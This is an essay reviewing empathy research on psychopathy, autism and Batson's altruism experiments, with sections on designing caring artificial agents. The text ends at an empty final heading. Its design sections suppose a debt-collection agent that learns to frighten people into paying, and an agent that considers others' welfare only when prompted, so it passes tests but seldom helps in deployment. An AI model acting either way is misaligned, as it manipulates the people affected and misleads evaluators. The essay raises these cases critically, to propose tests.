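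In the experiment, prisoners looked at pictures of a room with dots on its walls and a human figure, or avatar, standing in it. The prisoner could see every dot, but the avatar could see only those in front of it. Suppose two dots were in front of the avatar and one was behind it. On some trials the prisoner had to say how many dots the avatar could see (two), which requires deliberately taking its perspective. On others he had to say how many he could see himself (three), and he could ignore the avatar.

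Most people cannot fully ignore the avatar. They take longer to say "three" when the avatar sees two than when it also sees three. Psychologists call this delay altercentric interference, and many take it as a sign that people register what others see even when they have no reason to.

Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did as well as the others when asked about the avatar's view, but the avatar slowed them down significantly less when they were asked about their own. According to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018), prisoners who were slowed down less also tended to have more assault charges. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the smaller delay, since the high scorers were better at ignoring something that distracts most people.

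It is less certain that the task measures perspective-taking. A figure facing one wall may draw the viewer's attention to that wall just as an arrow would. The high scorers might then be unusually good at ignoring distractions, whether or not the distraction is a person. That would be a difference in attention, not specifically in empathy. It would still matter outside the laboratory, because a stranger in trouble is often a distraction from what someone is doing.

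Either way, "intact cognitive empathy" is too simple a description of psychopathy. Chang and colleagues also found exceptions among studies that did ask people to think about others' minds. In one, adolescents with strong callous traits watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party and were worse than their peers at judging what the characters felt. In another, adults with psychopathy could tell which object a cartoon character loved, but had difficulty when they also had to keep track of what a second character loved.

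According to Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers thinks psychopathic people can consider others' thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal that requires it. This would explain how the same person can be skilled at manipulation, as a confidence trickster is, but oblivious in everyday situations where they usually have no such goal, such as walking past someone in tears. The experiment supports this view only indirectly, because the prisoners were following the researchers' instructions rather than pursuing their own goals.

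### The dispute over emotional deficits

The standard view is still that people with psychopathy feel less for others. Radecki, Kiehl and Cecchetti (2023), for example, call reduced affective empathy "a hallmark of psychopathy". The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen thinks the evidence for this is poor. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies published between 1980 and 2023 that measured empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists. It covers 66 studies with 5,711 participants in total.

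The studies reported 1,672 statistical results, and only 182 of them (about 11%) were significant. That is still more than the roughly 84 that chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold if psychopathy had no relation to empathy. But researchers often test several versions of a hypothesis and report the one that works, which also produces extra significant results. Larsen and colleagues suspect that this happened, because studies with more statistical power had a smaller proportion of significant results, when they should have been better at detecting a real difference.

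Counting significant results is a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The average study in the review had about 87 participants. A study of that size, split equally into high and low scorers, would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations about 96% of the time, but a difference of 0.2 only about 15% of the time. Finding significant results only 11% of the time is therefore hard to reconcile with a large deficit, provided that the tests measure empathy well, but it is consistent with a small one. A meta-analysis would have estimated the size of the deficit directly. Larsen's team decided against one because so many studies had left out results or necessary statistics that about half the data would have been missing or based on guesswork.

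The tests may be the greater problem. The review covered emotion recognition tests, in which people name the feeling in a face or a video, and empathy assessments, most of which rely on self-report. Baron-Cohen's account predicts normal recognition, so only null results for *affective* empathy count against it, and many of those come from self-reports by people with a reputation for lying. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster*, which summarizes the review, notes that many of the tools also have doubtful or unknown validity.

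Brain scans don't rely on self-report, but they have not settled the matter. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen argues that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind. Results for the insula, for example, conflict. Meffert's team and Shane and Groat found weaker responses there when offenders simply watched. Healio's *Psychopaths’ brain activity indicated less concern for others’ well-being* (2013) reports that Decety's group found stronger insula responses in psychopathic prisoners who saw people being hurt, along with weaker responses in frontal regions that the researchers associate with concern. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2021) also found stronger insula responses in psychopathic offenders who watched violent film scenes.

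Different films and tasks might explain this, and the insula responds to many things besides other people's pain. But if researchers can interpret either a weak or a strong response as a sign of psychopathy, the scans are a weak test of the theory.

Other recent work is more favourable to the standard view. *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, 2026) summarises a 2025 review by Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues of psychopathic traits in the general population. People with more of these traits tended to tolerate pain better, and their brains responded less to pain in others. The suggested explanation is that people who are less bothered by their own pain may not appreciate how much they hurt someone else. Because the review covers the general population, it does not directly contradict Larsen's conclusion about people assessed with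 the checklists.

Very few of these studies gave participants a chance to help anyone. *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer et al., 2018) is an exception. Violent offenders and a comparison group played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the decision. Before each game, participants watched either a neutral video or one intended to arouse empathy.

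The offenders gave less than the comparison group after both kinds of video, yet they had no systematic impairment on the empathy measures, so those measures did not capture whatever made them less generous. The empathy videos did substantially increase giving in both groups. This is the best evidence here that an aroused response can affect what such people do at their own expense, and it is more encouraging than the picture of a person whom nothing can move. However, the effect depended on the researchers showing a suitable video just beforehand, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

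The evidence makes a complete absence of affective empathy unlikely in most people with the diagnosis. A weaker *spontaneous* response is more plausible, though the evidence for it comes from small studies that disagree about the details.

### Consequences for design

Better social understanding alone could make an artificial agent more like a confidence trickster, who reads people's feelings in order to exploit them. For example, a debt-collection agent might learn that frightened people pay sooner. If its developers then improve its ability to detect fear, it will become better at frightening people, unless its objective penalizes frightening them.

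Meffert's and Drayton's results point to a further problem, even for an agent that can respond to people in the right way. Suppose an agent gives another person's welfare enough weight to help when its instructions mention that person, and no weight otherwise. It will pass every test if developers always mention the person, but if users do so in only one real situation out of 20, it will help in only 5% of them.

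Developers could test for this by adapting Drayton's experiment, making the other person irrelevant to the assigned task. They might ask an agent for the fastest delivery schedule and include, among the records it has to read, a note that one driver has an injured back. They would then compare its schedule with the one it produces when the driver is healthy. An agent that lightens the injured driver's load only after it is told to consider the staff can take his welfare into account but isn't disposed to do so unprompted.

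Chang and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathy might behave better if they learned to deliberately pay attention to other people's faces and circumstances. The equivalent for a machine is a standing instruction to consider everyone affected, which is easy to add and isn't weakened by fatigue. It might prevent a good deal of harm. But the agent's regard for others would last only as long as the instruction, and whoever controls the instructions could delete it.

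## Autism: caring about others while finding them hard to read

Baron-Cohen describes autism as roughly the reverse of psychopathy. In his view, autistic people respond to other people's feelings but often have trouble working out what those feelings are. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024), a systematic review, adds that autistic people who misread someone may hurt them by accident.

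If he is right, an agent can care about people without being good at reading them. The evidence that autistic people care about others is fairly good, though much of it comes from self-reports. The evidence that they read others poorly is less clear than it once seemed, partly because non-autistic people misread autistic people too.

### From mindblindness to two kinds of empathy

In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith asked whether autistic children have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. They acted out a story with dolls in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then asked each child where Sally would look for the marble. Most of the autistic children answered "in the box", overlooking the fact that Sally didn't know about the move. The researchers concluded that autistic children as a group do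 not use a theory of mind.

Baron-Cohen later called this "mindblindness" and argued that it was universal in autism. Some writers took it to mean that autistic people lack every kind of empathy.

Many autistic children and adults pass theory-of-mind tests, so the deficit is not universal. Several teams also failed to reproduce the best-known results. In 2019 the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the autistic scholar Remi Yergeau reviewed these failed replications and rejected the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Baron-Cohen's own large studies found that autistic people scored lower on average, but that roughly 40–60% scored in the normal range or above on some tests.

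Baron-Cohen now separates the two kinds of empathy. His Autism Research Centre reports that autism mainly affects cognitive empathy and leaves affective empathy intact, although both may be impaired in autistic people who also have an intellectual disability. He calls autistic people "zero-positive" because they are good at systemizing, or finding rules, and he thinks this leads many of them to a moral code. Someone who looks for rules in everything may also ask what rule would be fair to everyone, and object when people make exceptions for themselves.

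### Comparing autistic boys with callous boys

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested the contrast between autism and psychopathy directly. They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16:

- 21 had a diagnosis of autism.
- 21 had "psychopathic tendencies", which meant that teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callous, unemotional traits.
- 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits.
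- 31 had neither and served as the comparison group.

The researchers measured feeling by describing situations and asking each boy how strongly he would feel a particular emotion. In one situation, he had made fun of a quiet girl until she cried, and he rated how guilty he would feel. They measured caring by asking him to imagine being aggressive towards another boy, either after being provoked or to get something he wanted. He then rated how much he would care about various outcomes, including making the other boy feel bad.

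Participants took two tests of knowing. In the first, they read a story about a boy who secretly moves some chocolate, unaware that a girl is watching him through a window, and had to say where the boy *thinks* the girl will look for it. In the second, they described cartoons in which two triangles moved as if one were trying to trick the other.

When boys imagined using aggression to get something, those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings, and more about being the boss, than comparison boys did. They also reported less fear, averaging 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.90 for comparison boys and 3.09 for autistic boys. The autistic boys' answers about victims did not differ reliably from those of the comparison boys, and the autistic boys said they would feel worse about their own aggression than the boys with psychopathic tendencies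 did. Boys who had conduct problems without callous traits resembled the comparison group throughout.

Each question about caring included what the other person felt, for example that the boy had forgotten a friend's birthday and made the friend sad. The boys did not have to work this out, so an autistic boy could not seem uncaring just because he had difficulty reading people. However, the boys were only predicting how they would feel. They could say they would care about a victim without giving anything up, and they knew that a researcher would see their answers.

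The results for understanding are less clear. Autistic boys scored lower than the comparison boys on both tests, but they still averaged 13.2 out of 14 on the chocolate story, where the callous boys all had perfect scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test cannot separate the groups well when nearly everyone gets nearly full marks. On the triangles, autistic boys averaged 11.2 and comparison boys 13.8. The callous boys averaged 12.3 and did not differ reliably from either group. The study therefore provides better evidence that autistic and callous boys differ in concern than that they differ in understanding.

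### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Researchers have often measured cognitive empathy in autism with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Baron-Cohen's group developed. Participants see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is feeling (Montgomery, Allison and colleagues, 2016, *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy and Emotion Recognition?*). On one item, the correct answer is "distrustful". Autistic adults tend to score lower than other adults.

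Critics doubt that the score measures how well someone reads minds. In The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, researchers who reviewed the test argue that people may choose "distrustful" by eliminating three words that seem worse, so someone who thinks the eyes look tired could still score the point. In everyday life, people don't have four words to choose from. The British Psychological Society reports that when people without a clinical diagnosis answered in their own words, only about 40% of the answers matched the official answer even in being positive or negative.

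Scores on the test also depend on vocabulary. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found that scores on a short version were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately to other measures of cognitive empathy. A person who is unsure what the words mean will lose points even if they read faces well.

The critics reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test and found that 63% reported none of six standard kinds of evidence that the scores were valid. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) then analysed nine large sets of scores. If the items measured a single ability, or a few related ones, the answers should have correlated in a matching pattern, but none of the patterns they tried fitted well.

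The test's defenders include Murphy and Hall, who objected that failing to report evidence of validity is different from lacking it. They also thought the critics paid too much attention to the test's internal structure and too little to how its scores relate to other measures. *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2025) is the critics' reply to them.

Murphy and Hall's first point is fair, but one common argument for the test is close to circular. Montgomery and colleagues count it in the test's favour that it distinguishes autistic from non-autistic people. This supports the test only if we already know that autistic people are worse at reading minds, so researchers cannot then use the same low scores to prove it. Autistic people do score lower, but their scores could partly reflect something other than mind reading, and so could a machine's high score.

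### The double empathy problem

In 2012 the autistic researcher Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, whereas everything so far treats misunderstanding as a failure on the autistic person's side. He called this the "double empathy problem", and argued that people with very different experiences and ways of communicating find each other hard to understand. The autistic activist Jim Sinclair had made a similar point in a letter to a journal editor in 1988.

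Suppose an autistic engineer tells a colleague, "Your calculation is wrong." She means only that, but he thinks she is angry with him. He hints that he is hurt, and she misses the hint. Each has misread the other, but because most people communicate as he does, others are likely to conclude that *she* lacks empathy.

Milton's critique also applies to how clinicians and researchers measure social ability. The Social Responsiveness Scale, a widely used questionnaire about children's social behaviour, asks whether other children regard the child as odd or weird. A "yes" counts as a sign that the child has trouble with social give and take, although it describes how the other children behave.

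Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, list evidence that non-autistic people also misread autistic people. They have difficulty identifying autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and they overestimate how self-centred autistic people are. Some have said they were helping an autistic partner when observers could find no sign of help. The paper also cites experiments on movement, in which both autistic and non-autistic observers predicted the actions of people in their own group better than those of people in the other group.

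Baron-Cohen's own centre now studies the double empathy problem and calls it a "finding". This is a large change from mindblindness, which placed the whole difficulty in the autistic person. But there is more evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people than that autistic people understand each other especially well.

### Passing a story along a chain

In the best-known test of the further claim, *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues had 72 adults play a version of the children's game Telephone in nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure that contained 30 details. That person retold it to the second, who retold it to the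 third, and so on.

On average, participants passed on 12.4 details in non-autistic chains and 13.0 in autistic chains, but only 8.9 in mixed chains. Participants in mixed chains also reported less rapport with their partners than those in non-autistic chains. Milton's theory predicts these results, which are evidence against the view that autistic people communicate poorly with everyone.

The article says that details disappeared faster in the mixed chains, but its statistical model doesn't support this. In the model, non-autistic chains lost about 2.15 details with each retelling and mixed chains about 1.58. The mixed chains did worse because they started lower, with about 14 details instead of 20 from the first person, who was always non-autistic. The researchers suggest that the first speakers may have been anxious about talking to an autistic listener or may have simplified the story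 for them. But there were only three mixed chains, so their first speakers might just have happened to remember less. When the researchers adjusted for the low start, a smaller disadvantage remained.

The 2025 study was much larger, with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The researchers had planned for 54 chains of six and registered their predictions in advance. Each chain passed on one fictional and one factual passage. Only some participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic.

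The main result of the first study did not recur, as mixed chains passed on about as much as the others. The data favoured a model in which the type of chain made no difference, by about 8 to 1 for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. As in 2020, autistic and non-autistic chains did not differ significantly overall. However, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster, a difference that the researchers had not predicted and that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

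People in non-autistic chains reported more rapport than people in mixed chains, but autistic and mixed chains hardly differed. Participants who knew whether their partners were autistic tended to report slightly more rapport.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used the same method with a puzzle toy that participants twisted into the shape of a dog, and again found no disadvantage for mixed chains. The 310 participants appear to be largely the same people as before, so this result adds less new evidence than a separate sample would.

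Crompton and colleagues suggest that their second sample was more varied, so differences in age, gender or background may have hidden the effect of autism. Some autistic participants may also have "masked", or worked hard to appear non-autistic. Masking could make a conversation go more smoothly but harm the person's mental health over time. Retelling a story is also much simpler than an ordinary conversation, in which people interrupt, hint and change their minds.

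These explanations are possible, but the larger study is better evidence than the first. Autistic people can evidently pass on information well, which counts against a general inability to communicate. The studies do not reliably show that communication breaks down when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other. The studies also provide little evidence about empathy, since someone can repeat a story about a bear without knowing how the listener feels.

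### Alexithymia

Some autistic people do have difficulty with emotions, and this may be partly explained by alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying one's own emotions. Someone with it may notice a tight chest and a racing heart without knowing whether they are angry, frightened or ill. Alexithymia is common among autistic people, but many don't have it, and some non-autistic people do. Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook have argued that alexithymia, not autism itself, causes many of the emotional difficulties that researchers attribute to autism.

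Alexithymia could affect both kinds of empathy. Someone who cannot tell their own sadness from tiredness has less information for judging whether a friend is sad. They may also become upset when the friend cries but not recognise this as a response to the friend. If a questionnaire asks whether other people's troubles move them, they might answer "no" even though their heart races when the friend cries.

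If so, studies that include more people with alexithymia should find less affective empathy in autism. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress and empathy concern* (2026) notes that some studies do report less affective empathy in autistic people than in non-autistic people, while others report as much or more. But the findings may also vary because some researchers measure only empathic concern, others measure only personal distress, and others add the two together. An autistic person who leaves the room because they find someone's crying unbearable might score high on distress, even though someone watching might conclude that they don't care.

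"Intact affective empathy" therefore describes autistic people on average, and may not apply to those who also have alexithymia. Questionnaires about emotion do not show whether such a person would still act for a friend's sake.

### Can people be moral without empathy?

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether morality comes from feeling or from reason. Hume thought it came from feeling, and Immanuel Kant thought it came from reason. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue for Kant's side. Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality*, summarise her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

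- Psychopaths lack empathy and are indifferent to other people's rights and needs.
- Autistic people also lack empathy in some ways, but they care about doing the right thing.
- A lack of empathy therefore cannot by itself explain why psychopaths are amoral.
- What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is respect for reasons. They see that something is a reason to act and feel bound by it, and they work out rules to follow.

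Kennett's example was Jim Sinclair. Sinclair saw a woman sobbing and did not know what to do, but thought about it and decided to touch her. Sinclair then adopted a rule that a crying person needs touch for comfort. On Kennett's reading, Sinclair used reasoning to do what empathy does for other people.

Mara Bollard replied that the example shows the opposite. Sinclair responded to the woman's despair first, and without some concern for her would have had no reason to look for a rule. In Bollard's view, autistic people often act on rules, but affective empathy leads them to create those rules.

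Victoria McGeer takes a position between the two. She agrees with Kennett that many autistic people prefer to live by rules and that empathy does not explain their morality, but she doubts that respect for reason is their main moral motive. People grow up with many rules, from not hitting anyone to keeping elbows off the table, and emotion makes some rules matter more than others.

Coelho and colleagues tried to settle the question by studying ten autobiographies by autistic people. They concluded that the writers do empathise, though differently from non-autistic people, and that this supports Hume's side. Autistic people's own accounts are useful, but ten people who wrote books about their lives may not be typical. Most of them also grew up without a diagnosis, and may have relied on rules because nobody around them understood what they needed.

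Kennett's argument depends on autistic people lacking the kind of empathy that matters for morality. If they mainly have trouble with *cognitive* empathy, as Baron-Cohen and Jones's team believe, they are not an example of morality without feeling. Bollard's reading of Sinclair then looks more natural. But Kennett's conclusion could still be true, because Sinclair might have judged, without any emotion, that someone's distress is a reason to help. To find out, researchers would need to study people who feel little for others but still make sacrifices for them when nobody is watching, and none of these studies looked for such people.

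The two readings also predict different behaviour when a rule fails. Suppose a crying woman flinches at Sinclair's touch. Someone who cares about her will stop and try something else, as will someone who follows the rule because it is a reasonable way to comfort people. But someone who follows it only because it is the rule may keep touching her.

### What a caring agent can get wrong

An artificial agent could give people's welfare a high weight and still harm them. Suppose the agent values a person's welfare as much as its own (*w* = 1), and helping reduces its own welfare by 2 units. Its help benefits the person by 5 units if it has understood what they need, but harms them by 3 if it has misread them. An agent that is right 90% of the time produces an average benefit of 4.2 units, which is more than it loses by helping. At 50% the average benefit is 1 unit, which is less than it loses.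 At 30% the person is worse off by 0.6 units on average. Raising *w* doesn't solve this problem. If the agent wrongly believes that it is right 90% of the time, a higher *w* only makes it more willing to act on bad guesses.

Misreading people is easier to correct than indifference. Earlier research that Jones's team cites suggests that autistic people show as much concern as anyone else once they have enough information about another person's point of view. A machine that cares but misreads people could likewise improve by asking "Do you want help with this, or would you rather be left alone?" An indifferent machine could use the answer to exploit the person.

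Under Milton's theory, an agent's accuracy may also depend on who it is reading. The experiments on expressions and movement support this, although the larger study of chains found no such effect when people passed on a story. A machine trained mostly on the faces and conversations of non-autistic people might read those people well but misjudge an autistic user, for example by mistaking a blunt message for an angry one. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for different groups. They should also ask the people in the test what they felt instead of relying on outside observers, who may misread them as the machine does.

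Developers should also check how much work users do to make themselves understood. If autistic users learn to add cheerful phrases so that an assistant stops apologising to them, the assistant's accuracy will appear to rise even though it understands them no better.

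## Batson's experiments: when empathy produces help, escape or unfairness

Most of the studies of offenders and autistic people recorded what participants felt or said they would do. Daniel Batson gave people what looked like a real chance to make a sacrifice for a stranger, and varied the circumstances to find out why they helped.

Few psychologists dispute that people who feel for someone in need are more likely to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cites a 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues that found the link among 680 people online, which is reassuring because many of the older experiments were small. Psychologists disagree about the motive. People may help for the other person's sake, or only to end their own discomfort, avoid blame or feel good about themselves. Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathic concern makes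 people want the other person's good for its own sake.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

In 1981 Batson and four colleagues had 44 students watch what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, doing a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working for the researchers, and the video was a recording. She appeared to be in pain, and after the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student watching whether they would take her place.

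To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very similar to the student's own or very different. To vary escape, they told some students that they could go home if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. The percentages of students who agreed to take the shocks were:

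| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Both sides in the dispute expect the low-empathy results. Students who felt little for Elaine still disliked watching her suffer. Most of them left when they could, and most took her place when that was the only way to stop watching, which is typical of personal distress.

The two explanations differ in what they predict for students with high empathy who were free to leave. If empathy were just stronger discomfort, these students should have left too, because leaving was an easier way to end it than taking the shocks. But 10 of the 11 stayed to help. Leaving would have done nothing for Elaine, so their choice fits a concern for her welfare. Results from the students who had to keep watching can't distinguish the two explanations, because someone who wanted relief and someone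 who wanted to help Elaine would both have reason to swap places with her.

Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. The gap between 18% and 91% is eight people, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about twice in a thousand experiments. Batson's team found the same pattern with a different person in need and with other ways of making it easy to leave.

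The pattern did not hold when helping became more painful. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy now tended to help only if they could not easily leave. Batson's explanation is that they still cared but their fear of pain was stronger. This is plausible, since an agent can give another's welfare the same weight as before and still refuse to help when helping requires a greater sacrifice. However, it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever someone with high empathy fails to help, Batson can say the sacrifice was too great.

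### Can people escape by leaving?

The experiment assumes that students who leave will stop feeling bad about Elaine. That may be true of a stranger, but someone who walked out on their own suffering mother would expect to keep thinking about her for a long time. If high empathy has a similar effect, people might help to relieve their own distress even when they are free to leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to forget the person. Empathy was still associated with helping among those who expected to forget easily.

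Another selfish motive for helping is fear of what others will think. In a 1986 experiment by Fultz, Batson and colleagues, participants read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. The researchers asked some participants to read objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt, then unexpectedly invited everyone to spend time with her over the next month. In one version, the replies went into sealed envelopes and Janet would never learn that anyone had refused. In the other, both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both versions, participants who had imagined her feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively.

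This is one of the better human tests of whether people care about another's welfare when helping requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. But the participants only promised their time, and they were directly invited to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that religious participants may still have feared punishment from God, since a sealed envelope would not hide their answers from him.

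People may also help to follow a moral principle or social norm, or out of a habit formed when others rewarded them for helping. These motives aren't selfish, but Janet's welfare isn't the ultimate goal either, and Batson didn't design his experiments to rule them out.

### Cialdini's rival explanation

Batson raised empathy for Elaine by making her resemble the participant. The psychologist Robert Cialdini suspected that such similarities blur the line between self and other. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argued that people help those in whom they see part of themselves, a feeling they called "oneness". They argued that help is not selfless if the helper doesn't fully distinguish themselves from the person in need. They called such help "nonaltruistic" instead of selfish, because the contrast between selfish and selfless makes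 little sense without two separate people.

In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that the person had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathic concern and oneness with the person. They rated oneness by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and saying how far they would use the word "we" for the relationship.

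Both concern and oneness predicted helping, with a correlation of 0.45 for concern and 0.76 for oneness. When the researchers put both into one statistical model with sadness and personal distress, oneness alone accounted for 30% of the differences in helping and concern alone for less than 0.4%. They found the same pattern when the person had died and left two orphaned children, and when someone only needed help making a phone call. It also held when they analysed near strangers separately, so a sense of duty to friends and family cannot explain all of it.

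However, the students only said how much they would help someone, such as a homeless acquaintance, and did not have to give that help. The researchers also measured oneness but did not manipulate it, so they could not show that it caused the willingness to help. Participants rated their concern after deciding how much to help, which may have affected their ratings. Cialdini's team did address the possibility that their concern scale was less precise than their oneness scale, by showing that it was at least as reliable.

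Batson's team replied the same year with two experiments. The team measured merging in three ways, including the overlapping circles and a comparison of participants' ratings of their own traits and the other person's. It found that empathy still contributed to helping. Batson also denies that concern depends on seeing the other person as similar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a more basic objection. If Sophia saves money at 30 to live comfortably at 70, she is being selfish, because the two Sophias are the same person. For help to be selfish in this sense, the helper would have to believe that she *is* the person she helps. Choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that she believes this. Cialdini's team had themselves proposed only a merger of "conceptual" identities, and did not expect one person to feel it when another stubs a toe.

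This objection seems right, so oneness could as easily be a cause of altruism as an alternative to it. But the objection doesn't settle which feeling causes the help. In *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, Cialdini's side argued that oneness explains costly help and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. An engineer who agrees with Cialdini would work on how an agent represents itself and others, while one who agrees with Batson would work on how much the agent values others.

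### Sheri and the waiting list

Even if empathy makes people value someone's welfare, it may do so at other people's expense. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) tested this. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but children ahead of her because of greater need or a longer wait would then have to wait longer.

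Among participants who had listened objectively, 33% moved Sheri up. Among those who had imagined how she felt, 73% did.

The researchers' other experiment suggests that empathy can make concern for one person outweigh fairness without changing people's ideas of what is fair. Participants had to assign two workers to a desirable and an undesirable task. Those who felt empathy for one of the workers were more likely to favour that person. Yet those who did so agreed with the other participants that favouring one worker was less fair and less moral.

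The instruction to imagine Sheri's feelings may have hinted that the researchers wanted participants to help her. Participants also heard from only one child. If all the children had described their lives, empathy might have made participants want to help several of them at once. People who decide about waiting lists rarely hear from everyone on them, though, and a third of the objective listeners also moved Sheri up.

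### Bloom's case against empathy

Paul Bloom uses Sheri's case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He objects to affective empathy, but not to understanding people or wishing them well. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up whatever it points at and leaves everything else dark.

Bloom thinks this makes empathy narrow, since people can feel for one or two others at a time but not for a thousand. He also considers it biased, because people empathize most readily with those who are attractive, nearby or similar to themselves, and insensitive to numbers. Suppose a faulty vaccine makes one little girl very ill, and her parents describe her suffering on television. Viewers may want to stop the vaccination programme even if a dozen other children would then die of the disease. They can't feel for those dozen because no one will ever know which children the vaccine would have saved.

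Other research supports much of this. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) describe evidence that people respond more strongly to a victim with a name, a photograph or a story, and that their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people in need.

Bloom instead proposes "rational compassion": caring about people without sharing their feelings, and using reason to decide how to help. A father can comfort a daughter who is afraid of a dog without being afraid himself. A donor can compare how many lives two charities save per pound without picturing any of the people saved.

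The experiment with Sheri doesn't fit this view well, however. Batson measures empathy by asking people how sympathetic, compassionate, tender and soft-hearted they feel. These feelings are empathic concern, or compassion, rather than a copy of the other person's pain. If compassion made people push Sheri ahead of needier children, then replacing shared feeling with compassion won't make anyone fair, and the fairness in rational compassion has to come from the reasoning.

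### Training compassion

Bloom has better support for his claim that people can care without suffering along with others. The neuroscientist Tania Singer and the psychologist Olga Klimecki distinguish compassion from what they call empathic distress, which is close to personal distress. Singer scanned the brain of the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard while he tried to share the pain of children in a Romanian orphanage, which he soon found unbearable. When he meditated on compassion instead, he felt warm towards the children and wanted to help them.

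In 2014 Klimecki, Singer and colleagues reported similar effects in volunteers without his experience. The volunteers first practised sharing other people's suffering, and then reported more negative feelings when they watched videos of people in distress. Next they trained in compassion by meditating on good wishes for someone close to them and gradually extending those wishes to strangers. Their negative feelings fell back and their positive feelings increased. Their brain activity also shifted from regions that respond to one's own pain towards regions that researchers associate with reward and affection.

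All the volunteers who did both kinds of training did them in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to such videos. The video results also concerned warm feelings rather than helping. A 2011 study by Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer used a computer game to measure helping. Players could use their own resources to help another player past an obstacle. People helped more after a short compassion training but not after a memory training. Those who had practised compassion for longer showed a larger increase in helping when the other player could not return the favour. This is better evidence than the video results, though very little was at stake in the game.

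### Replies from defenders of empathy

Defenders of empathy reply that its biases can change. Law and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people's social attitudes cause much of the bias, and that stories or imagination can extend empathy to distant people, at least for a while. They also point out that empathy affects whether people give at all, so a donor who chooses a moving but inefficient charity might otherwise have kept the money.

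Reasoning is also biased. People who sympathise with a particular victim are good at finding arguments for why that victim deserves help, and people who feel nothing can just as easily find excuses not to help.

The most direct evidence against Bloom comes from unusually generous people. Law's team compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 "effective altruists", who try to do the most good per unit of money, and 176 members of the public. By their own account, the effective altruists gave away about 16% of their income on average, the organ donors 10% and the public 4%. Effective altruists generally did better on reasoning and organ donors on empathy, as Bloom might expect. But across the groups, both abilities independently predicted more impartial and effective helping in the researchers' tests, and people who scored high on both were often the most willing to help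 this way.

These results are correlations, so they can't show that empathy made anyone impartial. Deciding on principle to care about strangers may lead someone to feel more for them. But if empathy inevitably narrowed people's concern, we would expect organ donors to have less of it than other people, and they appear to have more. Bloom's criticism applies better to people who rely on empathy alone to decide whom to help than to people who also check whether the decision is fair.

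### An exit and a waiting list for machines

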